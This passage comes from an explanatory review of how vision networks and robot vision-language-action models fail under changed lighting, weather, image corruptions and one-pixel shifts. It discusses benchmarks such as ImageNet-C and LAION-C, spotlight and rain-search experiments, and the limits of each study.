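3. If the network mislabels any of them, stop and record how far the settings have moved.
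4. Otherwise, keep the variations that most reduced the network's confidence in the right answer, and draw the next batch around them.
5. Give up after 15 rounds.

The search over camera settings follows the same steps. For ResNet18, a small, widely used convolutional network, changing the camera settings produced an error for 71% of the images, with a mean change of 1.83% of the available range. Changing the light produced an error for 42%, with a mean change of 6.52%. The results for all seven networks follow.

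| Network | Accuracy on new images of the training objects | Errors found by changing the camera | Errors found by changing the light |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.75 | 71% | 42% |
| ResNet18, pretrained | 0.76 | 58% | 36% |
| Anti-aliased network | 0.82 | 45% | 40% |
| Truly shift-invariant network | 0.80 | 53% | 25% |
| ViT (transformer) | 0.58 | 85% | 65% |
| DeiT (transformer) | 0.63 | 85% | 51% |
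| DeiT, distilled | 0.64 | 86% | 55% |

Each percentage in the last two columns comes from ten batches of only 20 images, so differences of a few points mean little. Even so, the networks made mistakes between the training examples, although the training data evenly spanned the conditions of use. This counts against Yuille and Liu's suspicion that networks interpolate well and extrapolate poorly, which would imply that collecting data across those conditions is enough.

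Madan and colleagues also plotted the settings of the mislabelled images and found no clear pattern, such as an angle or lamp position where errors clustered. The experiment therefore doesn't support the first premise of the case for physics, that networks fail systematically. If errors are scattered like this, an engineer can't fix them by filming more of one difficult condition, and can't attribute them to one missing piece of physics.

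Errors so close to correct answers are less surprising given that ResNet18 mislabelled about a quarter of ordinary test images. About a quarter of the space of settings was therefore wrong to begin with, and borders between right and wrong had to run all through it. Consistent with this, the three least accurate networks in the table also have the most errors nearby. If a quarter of the settings had been wrong, scattered independently, 15 random tries would have hit a wrong answer $1 - 0.75^{15}$, or 98.7%, of the time. The search made at least that many tries and succeeded for 42% of images, so most correct answers sat in fairly large regions where the light could change without harm. An attack rate of 42% would be much more alarming against a network that was right 99% of the time.

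Madan and colleagues consider two explanations for the errors. Both concern the network's decision boundary, the border in the space of inputs where its answer switches from one class to another. The first is that training leaves this boundary badly regularised, or too wiggly, with small spikes of wrong answers throughout the space, in which case smoothing the network would help. The second is that the network is smooth but puts the boundary in slightly the wrong place, because the true class boundaries in a high-dimensional space are too intricate for a finite dataset to trace. Hardly any training examples fall close enough to the true boundary to show where it is. Smoothing would then do nothing, and the remedies would be vastly more data or fewer dimensions.

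They could test this only on toy data. Each example was a list of numbers, all between −10 and 10 for one class and all between 20 and 40 for the other, so a threshold on any single number separates the classes perfectly. Networks with over 99% accuracy still made errors near almost every correct point until the training set became very large. Going from 20 numbers per example to 100 raised the data required almost a hundredfold, and with 500 numbers even 10 million examples were not enough. The errors formed one continuous zone at the edge of each class rather than isolated spikes, which favours the second explanation. Adding 20,000 of the errors to 100,000 training examples made no difference.

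The network's robustness depended heavily on its starting weights. When Madan and colleagues retrained one robust network from the same starting weights on fresh data, the search found errors for only 8% of points. With the same data but different random starting weights, it found errors for 99%.

They could not draw the same maps for the rendered objects, because nobody knows exactly where the true border between a car and a boat is in the space of images. They therefore prefer the second explanation by analogy, extending a result from two boxes of numbers to half a million pictures. If the analogy holds, it slightly strengthens the case for physics-aware perception. They propose reducing the number of dimensions as one remedy, though they did not test it, and a model that could account for the light separately would have fewer dimensions left to learn.

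The researchers also looked for errors on slightly altered versions of real photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. They tested CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images with captions, and found errors there too. However, the software that altered the photographs could only shift the camera, so these examples don't test the effect of lighting.

### Robots under a different lamp

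Errors in a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written or spoken instruction into robot movements, can make a robot knock things over. In *VLATest*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested seven of these models in a simulator on tasks such as picking up a can or moving one object next to another. They took the 1,434 test cases in which a model had succeeded under normal light and ran each one three more times, multiplying the strength of the light by a random factor between 1/20 and 20. On average, 61.3% of the cases still succeeded.

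OpenVLA-7b, the largest model, kept 77.9% of its successes, while Octo-small kept 17.2%. Wang and colleagues suggest that OpenVLA's vision components help because they learned from a wide range of images, whereas Octo learned only from pictures of robots at work. That's plausible, but OpenVLA-7b is also about 280 times as large as Octo-small. The task mattered as much as the model. When the robot had to move one object near another, 95% of successes survived, compared with 45% when it had to pick something up, perhaps because grasping requires a more exact position.

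Brightening did more harm than dimming. About 40% of cases succeeded when the light was more than eight times its normal strength, compared with about 60% when it was less than a fifth of normal. This is consistent with the optics, since strong light can saturate pixels, while dim light mostly reduces precision. People could still recognise the objects at both extremes, though. A change in overall strength is also one of the mildest disturbances a vision system faces, because software can largely reverse it and a real camera corrects much of it automatically by adjusting its exposure.

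The 61.3% figure calls for some caution. Wang and colleagues selected only cases that had already succeeded. This excluded failures unrelated to light, but it also meant that the score could only fall, and that if a case had first succeeded by luck, a later failure was attributed to the lighting. The models were also weak to begin with, and the best of them succeeded in 34.4% of the picking-up cases in normal light. All seven models date from 2022 to 2024.

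More recent models have the same problem. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) trained SmolVLA on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tabletop tasks, and then added one spotlight with a random height, colour, strength and beam width.

| Group of tasks | Normal light | Random spotlight | Random spotlight, after colour augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 81.2% | 15.4% | 77.4% |
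| Object | 89.4% | 7.8% | 91.6% |
| Ten longer tasks | 58.4% | 22.4% | 49.2% |

Each figure comes from 500 attempts, so chance can't explain drops of this size. When Watanabe and colleagues chose the spotlight to lower the success rate as much as possible, success fell to zero in all three groups.

These numbers are harder to interpret because the simulator's shadows and reflections were off during training and on in every test. The normal-light tests had them too, so switching them on cannot by itself explain the fall from 81.2% to 15.4%. But a spotlight presumably makes shadows and highlights stronger, and a model trained with ordinary shadows might have done better. The random spotlights could also be any colour, which is a much harsher change than a cloud passing over the sun.

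The most useful result, in the right-hand column, is that data augmentation brought success under random spotlights almost back to normal. Augmentation here meant training on copies of the images with randomly altered colours and sharpness. Since a network with the same architecture could do the task from the spotlit images, they still contained the information it required, and the unaugmented model's failure was brittleness in the strict sense.

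### The price of ignoring colour

Watanabe and colleagues used a crude augmentation that altered the hue (red, green, blue and so on), saturation (how vivid a colour is) and value (how bright it is) of the training pictures over very wide ranges. Hue could move anywhere around the colour wheel, so a red ball might be green in one picture and purple in the next, while the correct movement stayed the same. The easiest way for a network to learn from such pictures is to ignore colour.

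The augmented model had apparently learned to ignore colour. On greyscale images, the ordinary SmolVLA fell from 81.2% to 0% on the spatial tasks, while the augmented one scored 80.1%, about the same as in colour. The standard tests rarely require a robot to choose between two objects that differ only in colour, so ignoring colour did not lower the model's score.

Watanabe and colleagues gave a real robot arm a red ball and a blue ball of the same shape and told it which one to pick. In normal light, the undefended SmolVLA succeeded in 78.8% of 80 trials, and the augmented one in 48.8%. The augmented model succeeded 39 times and failed 41 times, and in 37 of the failures the robot took the wrong ball. The robot could grip the balls well but chose between them at random. Judged by the simulated scores alone, the augmented model would have seemed the more robust of the two.

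The solution was to keep hue fixed while still varying saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness. SmolVLA then succeeded in 95.0% of trials in normal light. Under a spotlight chosen to disrupt it, it succeeded in 88.8%, compared with 21.3% for the undefended model.

This choice reflects some physics, although the training uses no equation. Take a red surface whose red, green and blue pixel values are (180, 40, 30). Halving a white light gives (90, 20, 15), and a veil of white glare might give (230, 90, 80). By the standard formula the hue is 4 degrees in all three cases, because hue depends only on the ratios of the differences between the three values. Changes in white light therefore leave hue unchanged, and training on altered hues amounts to repainting the ball. In terms of $x = g(s, n)$, the crude augmentation changed the scene $s$ but trained the network to treat the change as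 a nuisance, which did no harm as long as the task ignored colour.

The rule doesn't hold under coloured light. Under a lamp that supplies a fifth as much red, the same surface would read (36, 40, 30), a yellowish green with a hue of 84 degrees. The physical spotlights were red, green or blue, so it isn't obvious why a model trained on fixed hues did so well under them. The cameras' automatic white balance, which was on throughout, may have corrected part of the tint.

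The benefit also depended on the model. With π0.5, a different vision-language-action model, success in normal light on the two-ball task was 47.5% undefended, 40.0% with crude augmentation and 51.3% with hue preserved. The margins of error are about 11 points each way, so the differences could be due to chance. Watanabe and colleagues think π0.5 was bad at telling colours apart before they trained it. They also tested SmolVLA on telling red from pink, which have similar hues and differ mainly in saturation and brightness. Preserving hue still gave the best result, 82.5% against 65.0% undefended, though over only 40 trials.

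These results partly support both sides of the argument about physics. Ordinary augmentation, which doesn't model light, removed most of the failures, as advocates of varied data would predict. But it went wrong when the alterations included changes that white light doesn't produce, and engineers need to understand light and surfaces to identify those changes. Lighting-aware training uses more of this knowledge by modeling the light explicitly.

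### Eight lamps and 256 pictures

Simulated light is only as good as the simulator, and changing real lamps takes time. Eight lamps that are each on or off have $2^8 = 256$ settings, counting the one where all are dark, and filming a robot task in every one of them would be tedious. Because light adds, nobody has to. If $I_k$ is the image with only lamp $k$ on, the image for any setting is

$$I = a_1 I_1 + a_2 I_2 + \dots + a_8 I_8,$$

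where each $a_k$ is 1 if the lamp is on and 0 if it is off. Eight single-lamp pictures therefore yield all 256 combinations. With values of $a_k$ between 0 and 1, the same eight pictures also cover every position of eight dimmer switches.

In their curtained box, Jin and colleagues recorded only four of the eight lamps individually (front, rear, left and right), so the figure of 256 follows from the physics and is not a count of their recordings. Their light-meter readings are a rough check that the light from separate lamps adds up in practice. At the centre of the box, the left lamp alone gave 73 lux and the right lamp 76, a total of 149, while the two together gave 144. The readings for the four single lamps add up to 311 lux, and all four together gave 330.

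The method works only if no pixel saturates, because clipped values no longer add correctly. Each picture also adds its own noise, so a sum of eight has nearly three times the noise of one. For a robot, the hardest requirement is that only the light may differ between recordings. Even when the arm replays the same movement, the recordings gradually diverge if an object starts a few millimetres out of place or slips slightly in the gripper, so Jin and colleagues had to check them by hand.

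Jin and colleagues tested whether images mixed from other recordings are good enough to train on. They trained one network on these computed images and another on real recordings made under the corresponding light, then ran each 20 times per task. The network trained on computed images succeeded 13 times at stacking cubes, compared with 14 for the network trained on real recordings. It succeeded 16 times compared with 19 at hanging a ring on a stand, and 5 compared with 7 at sorting shiny objects. None of these gaps means much alone, but all three favor the real recordings, so the computed images may be slightly worse.

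They also used the box to test how changing real light affects a network that performs well in its training light. The network stacked three cubes in 14 of 20 runs under the purple light it had trained in. It succeeded in 8 runs with the blue part of the light halved, 4 with all the light halved, and 2 with only the right-hand lamps halved. The drop from 14 to 8 could be due to chance, but the drop to 2 is very unlikely to be.

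In most failures the gripper closed beside the cube, and the robot then went through the stacking motion with an empty gripper. Jin and colleagues measured how far the gripper was from the red cube when it closed. The average error was 12 mm in the training light and 27 mm with the right-hand lamps halved. So the network's estimate of the cube's position was slightly off, by enough for the gripper to miss, but the network had not mistaken the cube for something else.

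### Cause, and frequency outdoors

If two runs differ only in the light and the robot succeeds in one and fails in the other, the light caused the failure, provided there are enough trials to rule out luck. That conclusion is harder to draw from road recordings, because at dusk the sun is low, traffic is heavier and pedestrians wear darker clothes. Controlled experiments still identify the cause only fairly coarsely. A spotlight adds a tint, a highlight and a shadow at once, and Watanabe and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test shadows or reflections separately.

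None of this tells us how often light causes failures outdoors. A system's overall failure rate is

$$\sum_n p(n)\, e(n),$$

where $e(n)$ is the failure rate in light of type $n$ and $p(n)$ is how often that light occurs. Controlled experiments measure $e(n)$, and the experimenter chooses $p(n)$. Suppose that SmolVLA succeeds 81.2% of the time in normal light and 15.4% under a troublesome lamp. If such lamps are present 1% of the time, its overall success rate is 80.5%. If they are present 20% of the time, it is 68.0%.

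The choices of $p(n)$ in these experiments are very unlike daylight. Madan and colleagues placed lamps evenly over a whole sphere, so about half of them shone from below, and gave them random colours. Their 42% is even further from a rate of failure outdoors, because it is the share of images for which a deliberate search found a bad setting. Wang and colleagues varied the strength of the light but not its direction or colour. Sunlight could be easier to handle, since it comes from above and is close to white for most of the day, or harder, since the sun can shine straight into the lens, which no lamp in these experiments was set up to do. To get an outdoor failure rate, someone would have to measure how often each kind of light occurs where the machine will work, or test the machine on recordings made there.

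## Corruption benchmarks and experiments on the causes of failure

A corruption benchmark is a test set of ordinary labelled photographs that have been damaged with software, for example by adding fog. Making one is much easier than waiting for real fog and labelling new photographs. The original labels still apply, and any fall in accuracy comes from the damage. The main weakness is that software fog may not look much like real fog.

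### How ImageNet-C works

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced ImageNet-C, which became the standard benchmark of this kind. It works as follows:

1. Take the ImageNet validation images, which networks do not train on.
2. Damage each one in 15 ways. Three are types of noise, four are types of blur, four come under weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness), and four are digital (contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression).
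3. Apply each corruption at five levels of severity, which gives 75 damaged copies of every image.
4. Run a network that has not trained on these corruptions, and record its error rate $E_{s,c}$ for each severity $s$ and corruption $c$.
5. Add up the five error rates for each corruption and divide by the total for AlexNet, the early network that persuaded many vision researchers to take up deep learning.

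The result is the corruption error:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}.$$

Suppose a network mislabels 40, 46, 52, 59 and 68% of the images at the five levels of fog, and AlexNet mislabels 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90%. The corruption error for fog is 265/350, or 76%. Dividing by AlexNet's errors allows for the fact that some corruptions are harder than others. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over all 15 corruptions, and lower is better. These are the values for ResNet-50, a widely used network of the time:

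| Group | Corruption error of ResNet-50 (AlexNet = 100) |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian 80, shot 82, impulse 83 |
| Blur | Defocus 75, frosted glass 89, motion 78, zoom 80 |
| Weather | Snow 78, frost 75, fog 66, brightness 57 |
| Digital | Contrast 71, elastic 85, pixelation 77, JPEG 77 |

They average 76.9, which matches the published mCE of 76.7 apart from rounding.

A network can have a low mCE simply because it is more accurate on all images, including clean ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also subtract each network's error on clean images before dividing. In the fog example, if the clean error is 24% for the new network and 43.5% for AlexNet, the extra errors add up to 265 − 5 × 24 = 145 for the new network and 350 − 5 × 43.5 = 132.5 for AlexNet. The ratio is now 109%, because fog raises the new network's error more than AlexNet's, even though the new network has the lower error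 at every level of fog.

ResNet-50 has the same pattern, with a relative mCE of 105.0%. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that corruption robustness in itself barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet. That is slightly harsh, since AlexNet gets 43.5% of clean images wrong and so has less accuracy to lose. Larger networks did improve on both measures, with ResNeXt-101 reaching an mCE of 62.2% and a relative mCE of 80.1%.

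The mCE is a limited guide to performance in bad weather. It counts JPEG compression as heavily as snow, and like any average it can hide a collapse in performance under one condition. Rain isn't among the 15 corruptions. The closest match, "spatter", imitates rain or mud on a lens, but Hendrycks and Dietterich put it in a separate set for use during development.

### Fog that depends on distance

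ImageNet-C makes its fog with the diamond-square algorithm, which generates random cloudy patterns and ignores the distance to objects. By Koschmieder's equation, when visibility is 200 m, a pedestrian 20 m away keeps 74% of their contrast and a lorry 100 m away keeps only 22%. ImageNet-C's fog may therefore hide a pedestrian who would be easy to see in real fog, or leave a lorry clearly visible when real fog would largely obscure it.

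*3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (2022) uses a scene's depth, the distance from the camera to each point, to make simulated corruptions follow the scene's geometry. Some datasets record this geometry in full. For ordinary photographs, a network called MiDaS estimates the depth from a single picture. The software can then thicken fog with distance, or blur the background while keeping nearby objects sharp, as a real lens does. The same method can produce training images with altered focus, camera motion and lighting.

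The test set uses physics to simulate fog, so the fog's accuracy depends on the depth estimates. If MiDaS underestimates the distance to a faraway hill, the hill gets too little fog.

### Networks that have already seen the corruptions

ImageNet-C tested networks on unfamiliar corruptions when they were trained only on ImageNet, whose pictures are mostly clean. Many current networks train on hundreds of millions of web images, including many that are blurred, noisy or foggy. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION-400M, a large web collection, for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions and easily found examples. A high ImageNet-C score for a model such as CLIP therefore may not show that it can cope with unfamiliar corruptions, because it may have seen similar ones in training.

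To separate the two, Li and colleagues invented six distortions too odd to be common online. They applied them at five strengths to photographs sorted into 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, to make LAION-C, a set of over 130,000 images. By a standard measure of the distance between image collections, LAION-C is about 70 from LAION, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C. They also point out that models do worse on LAION-C, but this is weaker evidence that the distortions are unfamiliar, because a test can be hard for other reasons.

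Some information survives the distortions. Li and colleagues tested a large transformer, pretrained on two billion web images, before and after extra training on distorted images.

| Distortion | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic of small pictures | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Bent vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Digital glitches | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Checkerboard of light and dark squares | 88.2% | 97.8% |
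| Overlaid geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Pasted-on image patches ("stickers") | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| None | 99.8% | 99.2% |

Most of the failures before the extra training were due to brittleness, because the images still held enough information for the task. The checkerboard, the closest of the six distortions to a change of light, was the mildest.

Li and colleagues tested 58 models and 19 people, who saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and earned a bonus for doing well. The best model beat the best person by a wide margin on stickers, shapes and the checkerboard. They were about level on the other three, though people did better than every model on the strongest vertical lines. A few years earlier, people had been far ahead on tests of this kind. Still, the models don't seem to have become more like people. Li and colleagues measured whether models and people got the same pictures wrong,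 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, and found values between 0 and 0.4. They suspect that models partly rely on pixels in the background.

These results cover models up to GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both released in 2024 and since replaced, so they are more likely to understate than overstate what current models can do. They also provide little evidence about weather, because a distortion that hardly exists on the web is almost by definition unlike fog, which is common there. For a car driving through fog, it makes no difference whether its network generalises to fog or remembers it, provided that the fog on the road resembles the fog in the training data. ImageNet-C is therefore still usable as a rough test of how networks handle fog, even though the objection by Li and colleagues invalidates it as a test of how they handle unfamiliar distortions.

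### Rain chosen to cause mistakes

An average over random corruptions can miss rare combinations that do much more harm. In *A Semantic Decoupling–Based Two-Stage Rainy-Day Attack for Revealing Weather Robustness Deficiencies*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched for such combinations in rain, targeting vision-language models, which connect pictures with text. A CLIP-type model, for instance, labels a picture by picking the description that matches it best.

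Six numbers control the simulated rain: the brightness, density, length, width, direction and blur of the drops. Another set controls soft pools of light added to the picture, because rain often comes with uneven lighting. For each photograph, the search first overlays a fixed rain pattern and adjusts only its strength, to bring the model close to a mistake. It then varies the drops and lighting together until the model chooses a wrong description, with penalties for changing the photograph too much. The test used 300 photographs from 30 categories.

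| Model | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under the chosen rain and light |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97% | 35% |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98% | 42% |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98% | 58% |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93% | 54% |

The drops caused most of the loss. When the search excluded drops, the four models lost 12 to 20 points, compared with 27 to 45 when it excluded lighting. The distorted pictures also caused errors in models that answer questions about images. LLaVA-1.5 fell from 68% correct to 38%, although nobody had tuned the pictures against it. The decline is less surprising because LLaVA-1.5 processes images with OpenAI's CLIP, one of the networks in the table.

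These figures describe the worst rain a search could find, and ordinary rain is much milder. On Meta-CLIP, the first stage alone, which adjusts only the strength of a fixed rain pattern, caused errors on at most 12.7% of the pictures. The simulated rain also differs considerably from real rain optically. The search could give the rain layer up to 70% of the weight in the blended image, whereas a real drop falling past a camera covers each pixel for perhaps 3% of a normal exposure. The simulated drops are painted streaks that don't bend light, so the experiment doesn't show how water on a lens affects the models.

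### Two thousand approaches to a stop sign

Real weather usually changes several conditions at once. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) studied such combinations at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They used CARLA, a driving simulator, in which a car approaches a stop sign at 30 mph (48 km/h) while five object detectors try to detect the sign. The first round combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog and the two angles of the sun with four degrees of obstruction, for a total of $3^5 \times 4 = 972$ runs. A second round of 1,056 runs added harsher weather and more obstacles.

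A run counted as safe if the detectors' average confidence reached 0.75 before the car was too close to stop comfortably, and then stayed there. Vassilev and colleagues calculate the stopping distance in metres as

$$\frac{s\,r}{3.6} + \frac{s^2}{250 f},$$

where $s$ is the speed in km/h, $r$ the reaction time in seconds and $f$ the friction of the road. With a reaction time of one second, this gives about 26 m on dry asphalt ($f = 0.75$) and 51 m on wet asphalt ($f = 0.25$).

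Vassilev and colleagues describe selected runs but don't give an overall failure rate. Many runs were safe. Among the weather settings, fog and a low sun angle did the most harm.

| Obstacle | Conditions | Confidence at 25.55 m | Distance at which confidence finally reached 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parked ambulance | Clear day | About 0 | 13.55 m |
| Parked ambulance | Rain at night | Near 0 | 12.55 m |
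| Parked ambulance | Cloud, rain and fog at night | Near 0 | 11 to 12 m |
| Altered sign | Clear, high sun | 0.40 | About 8 m |
| Altered sign | Thick fog, low sun | 0.02 | 11 to 12 m |

Vassilev and colleagues present the third run as an example of weather conditions compounding each other. But the ambulance alone had delayed recognition to 13.55 m, and cloud, rain, fog and darkness together delayed it by only another 2 m or so, which the car covers in about 0.15 seconds. The ambulance also hides part of the sign, so much of the delay may not be due to brittleness. Fog had a clearer effect on the sign with altered colour, contrast and texture, lowering confidence at the stopping distance from 0.40 to 0.02. But the last column shows the opposite effect, so we can't tell from five hand-picked runs how the factors combine.

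The study is too lenient on the runs in heavy rain, because it uses the dry stopping distance of 25.55 m for every run. By its own formula, a car in heavy rain would have to recognise the sign from about twice as far away. Vassilev and colleagues also drove a real car towards a stop sign, and again the detectors' confidence rose late or collapsed partway. But in those drives a person standing in front of the sign obscured it, so the drives don't validate the simulated weather, which Vassilev and colleagues admit is simplified.

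### Shortcuts and texture

None of these tests shows why a network fails. It may have learned a shortcut, a rule that works on the training images for the wrong reason. In The Gradient, Yuille and Liu recall that giraffes in early captioning datasets always stood near trees. Networks trained on these datasets failed to mention giraffes in pictures without trees, even when a giraffe filled most of the frame. In one experiment, researchers pasted a guitar into a photograph of a monkey in the jungle. The network labeled the monkey a person and the guitar a bird, presumably because people are more likely than monkeys to carry guitars, and birds are more common than guitars in a jungle.

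Texture can be a shortcut too. If fur is enough to pick out the cats in a training set, training may do little to teach a network the shape of a cat. Robert Geirhos and colleagues reported in 2019 that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet are biased towards texture. To counter this bias, they also made training images by repainting photographs in other styles, so that texture became a less reliable clue. According to Hendrycks and Dietterich, adding these images to the normal training set lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7% to 69.3%.

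So reliance on texture probably explains some of the fragility. It can't explain all of it, because 69.3% is still a lot of errors, and the repainted images may have helped partly by adding variety. The idea is at least plausible for weather, because texture usually has less contrast than an outline. As fog thickens, the weave of a coat falls below the sensor's noise before the wearer's outline does.

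### Fine detail and coarse detail

A related explanation involves spatial frequency, or how rapidly brightness changes across a picture. Noise differs from one pixel to the next, so much of it is at high frequencies. Fog changes slowly across the frame, so its patterns are mostly at low frequencies. A network that relies heavily on fine detail should therefore lose more accuracy from noise and blur than from fog or a change of brightness.

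ResNet-50's scores fit this fairly well. On clean images its error rate is 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%, a ratio of 55%. For brightness the ratio is 57%, so ResNet-50 keeps almost all of its advantage over AlexNet. It keeps less in fog (66%), and much less under noise (80 to 83%) and frosted glass (89%). But the scores are relative to AlexNet, which has its own weaknesses. Elastic stretching (85%) also fits less well, because it does as much harm as noise without being a matter of fine detail.

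Changing the network gives better evidence. Multigrid networks process a picture at several scales at once, so coarse structure is available at every stage. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that one such network had a clean error of 24.6%, slightly higher than ResNet-50's, but a lower mCE of 73.3%, and did noticeably better on noisy images.

If different corruptions disturb different frequencies, a fix for one may not help with another, so a network made robust to sensor noise may still fail in fog. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite work by Vasiljevic and colleagues in which training on one type of blur was not enough to handle other types.

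### Training data that leave the choice open

Often several rules fit the training data equally well. In Caltech101, for example, "has fins" and "has water behind it" both identify the fish. The choice between them may then depend on accidents such as the random starting weights. Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification. The toy networks of Madan and colleagues are an example, since their robustness depended heavily on their starting weights.

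Ordinary test scores don't show which rule a network has learned. Two older networks, a version of VGG-19 and a DenseNet-121, have clean error rates of 25.8% and 25.6%, but their mean corruption errors (mCEs) are 81.6% and 73.4%. Their designs differ, so the gap isn't pure chance, but someone comparing only the clean scores would have thought them equally good. Similarly, Li and colleagues compared nine models pretrained on the same two billion web images and found that their scores had a standard deviation of about 27 points on LAION-C and about 10 on older robustness tests.

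When the data fit two rules equally well, a problem called underspecification, a physical constraint might help by excluding the rule that depends on the lighting or the background. Another way to choose between the rules is to collect images with unusual backgrounds, such as photographs of fish on a kitchen table.

### One-pixel shifts

Networks can also change their answers when an image changes too little for people to notice. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, shifted images by a single pixel and compared a network's answers before and after. In their harshest tests, which shrank each photograph and placed it inside a larger frame, the answer changed up to 30% of the time. When they instead cropped the photograph and moved the crop by one pixel, the answer changed 5 to 14% of the time, depending on the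 network.

The main cause is that convolutional networks save work by repeatedly discarding some of their intermediate results, for example by keeping only every second position. A detector might respond only when a dog's nose is exactly at its centre. If the nose is at position 100, the response survives, but if it moves to position 101, the network discards that position and the response is lost. In InceptionResNetV2, these steps combine to keep one position in 60 in each direction, so only one shift in 3,600 is certain to leave the result unchanged. Blurring the intermediate results first would prevent this in a purely linear system, but neural networks aren't linear, and Azulay and Weiss found that blurring only partly solved the problem.

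Azulay and Weiss found that training on shifted copies of images makes networks insensitive to shifts only for images very similar to those in the training set.

In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) repeated the test on OpenCLIP and DINOv2, which learned from up to billions of images, to see whether much larger datasets helped. They measured changes in the label and in the model's internal summary of the image, which other software often builds on. For the summary, they checked whether its closest match among 1,300 pictures of the same class stayed the same.

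| Network | Label changes after a random one-pixel shift | Label changes after the worst one-pixel shift | Summary's closest match changes after the worst one-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5.5% | 13.6% | 53.7% |
| OpenCLIP | 5.6% | 14.6% | 43.0% |
| DINOv2 | 2.4% | 6.6% | 37.6% |

The results in the last column are alarming, but the test is very strict, because two of the 1,300 pictures may be almost equally close. For someone who only needs the label, the second column matters more, and DINOv2 does quite well there.

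Shifman and Weiss also found a remedy that needs no further training. Before the network runs, a fixed formula scores every possible crop of the picture, and the network receives only the highest-scoring crop. If the picture shifts by a pixel, the best crop usually shifts with it, so the network gets exactly the same input. For DINOv2, this cut the figure in the last column from 37.6% to about 5%, while accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.4%.

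A network can change its answer when the camera moves by a single pixel, whatever the weather, and this can distort the results of experiments on weather. If someone photographs a street on a clear day and again in fog, the camera will have moved by at least a pixel, so some of the network's answers would have changed even without the fog. A fair test also compares two clear pictures taken from slightly different positions, to measure the effect of movement alone.

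### Can data cover the combinations?

The case for physics-aware perception depends on the premise that ordinary data can't cover the possible combinations of nuisances. Yuille and Liu argue in The Gradient that the number of possible scenes grows exponentially with the number of objects that can be selected and arranged. Even a single car with 20 visible parts has $2^{20}$, or about a million, patterns of obstruction if any combination of parts can be hidden. They allow for exceptions such as medical scans, where the pancreas is always close to the duodenum.

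Vassilev and colleagues call testing every combination of conditions intractable for a broader set of factors, and suggest random sampling or a directed search. Five weather settings at three levels each give 243 combinations, but at ten levels each they give 100,000, and every new kind of obstacle adds as many again.

The number of combinations is a problem only if the factors interact. Suppose five factors, such as fog, rain and low sun, each lower a detector's confidence by an amount that doesn't depend on the others. Then testing ten levels of each takes 50 measurements instead of 100,000, and a network could learn about each factor separately. But if low sun in fog produces a glare that neither produces alone, someone has to collect examples of the two together. Researchers have to measure how much the factors interact, because the number of combinations doesn't show it.

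CLIP does much better on the older robustness tests than networks trained on ImageNet, a result that supporters of large datasets can cite. Shifman and Weiss quote researchers who expect robustness to come from the size of the dataset itself, without special design. Li and colleagues cite 2023 and 2024 studies by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, which found that test sets meant to contain unfamiliar image styles overlap with LAION-400M. This suggests that CLIP's robustness comes partly from training on similar images.

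This counts more against the premise than against CLIP. If a web-sized dataset already contains the conditions that researchers considered unfamiliar, ordinary data can cover a good deal. Memory doesn't fully explain the results either, since the best models also did well on distortions that Li and colleagues designed to be absent from the web.

However, the vision-language models that Hu and colleagues tested had also trained at this scale, and a search through a few rain and lighting settings still made them fail on roughly 40 to 65% of the pictures. Networks trained on billions of images also remain sensitive to one-pixel shifts. Large datasets seem to cover common conditions well but leave failures that a determined search can find. How much these failures matter depends on how often real weather produces the conditions that cause them.

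### From artificial corruption to natural change

Suppose that a new training method halves a network's errors on ImageNet-C. Will the network also make fewer errors in a real snowstorm?

Whether a method that improves benchmark scores also helps in real weather depends partly on how the method works. Hendrycks and Dietterich warned against training on the test corruptions, because that would make a network look more robust than it is. A method can follow this rule and still train on images that closely resemble those corruptions. Li and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Mintun and colleagues, which found that augmentations meant to improve robustness in general worked well only because they resembled the ImageNet-C corruptions. Such a method should help in a snowstorm to the extent that real snow resembles the benchmark's snow, but the benchmark can't measure that resemblance.

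Work on one-pixel shifts shows the same problem on a small scale. A network called AFC is designed to give exactly the same output after a cyclic shift, in which the column of pixels that leaves one side of the image reappears on the other. When a real camera turns slightly, however, one column leaves the picture and a new one enters. Shifman and Weiss found that AFC was perfect on cyclic shifts, but a realistic one-pixel shift could still change its closest match for about 10% of the images. The figure for DINOv2 was 38%, so most of the gain carried over to realistic shifts. But the artificial and real shifts differ by only one column of pixels, while a photograph overlaid with a random cloud pattern differs much more from a real foggy street.

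## Recordings made in real weather and through wet lenses

Recordings made in real weather include the headlights that drivers switch on, the spray behind lorries and the drops on the windscreen. Software can quickly add fog to a clear photograph, but it leaves out these other effects unless someone programs them in. Real recordings cost far more, because people have to wait for the weather, drive in it and then label pictures in which they often can't make out the objects.

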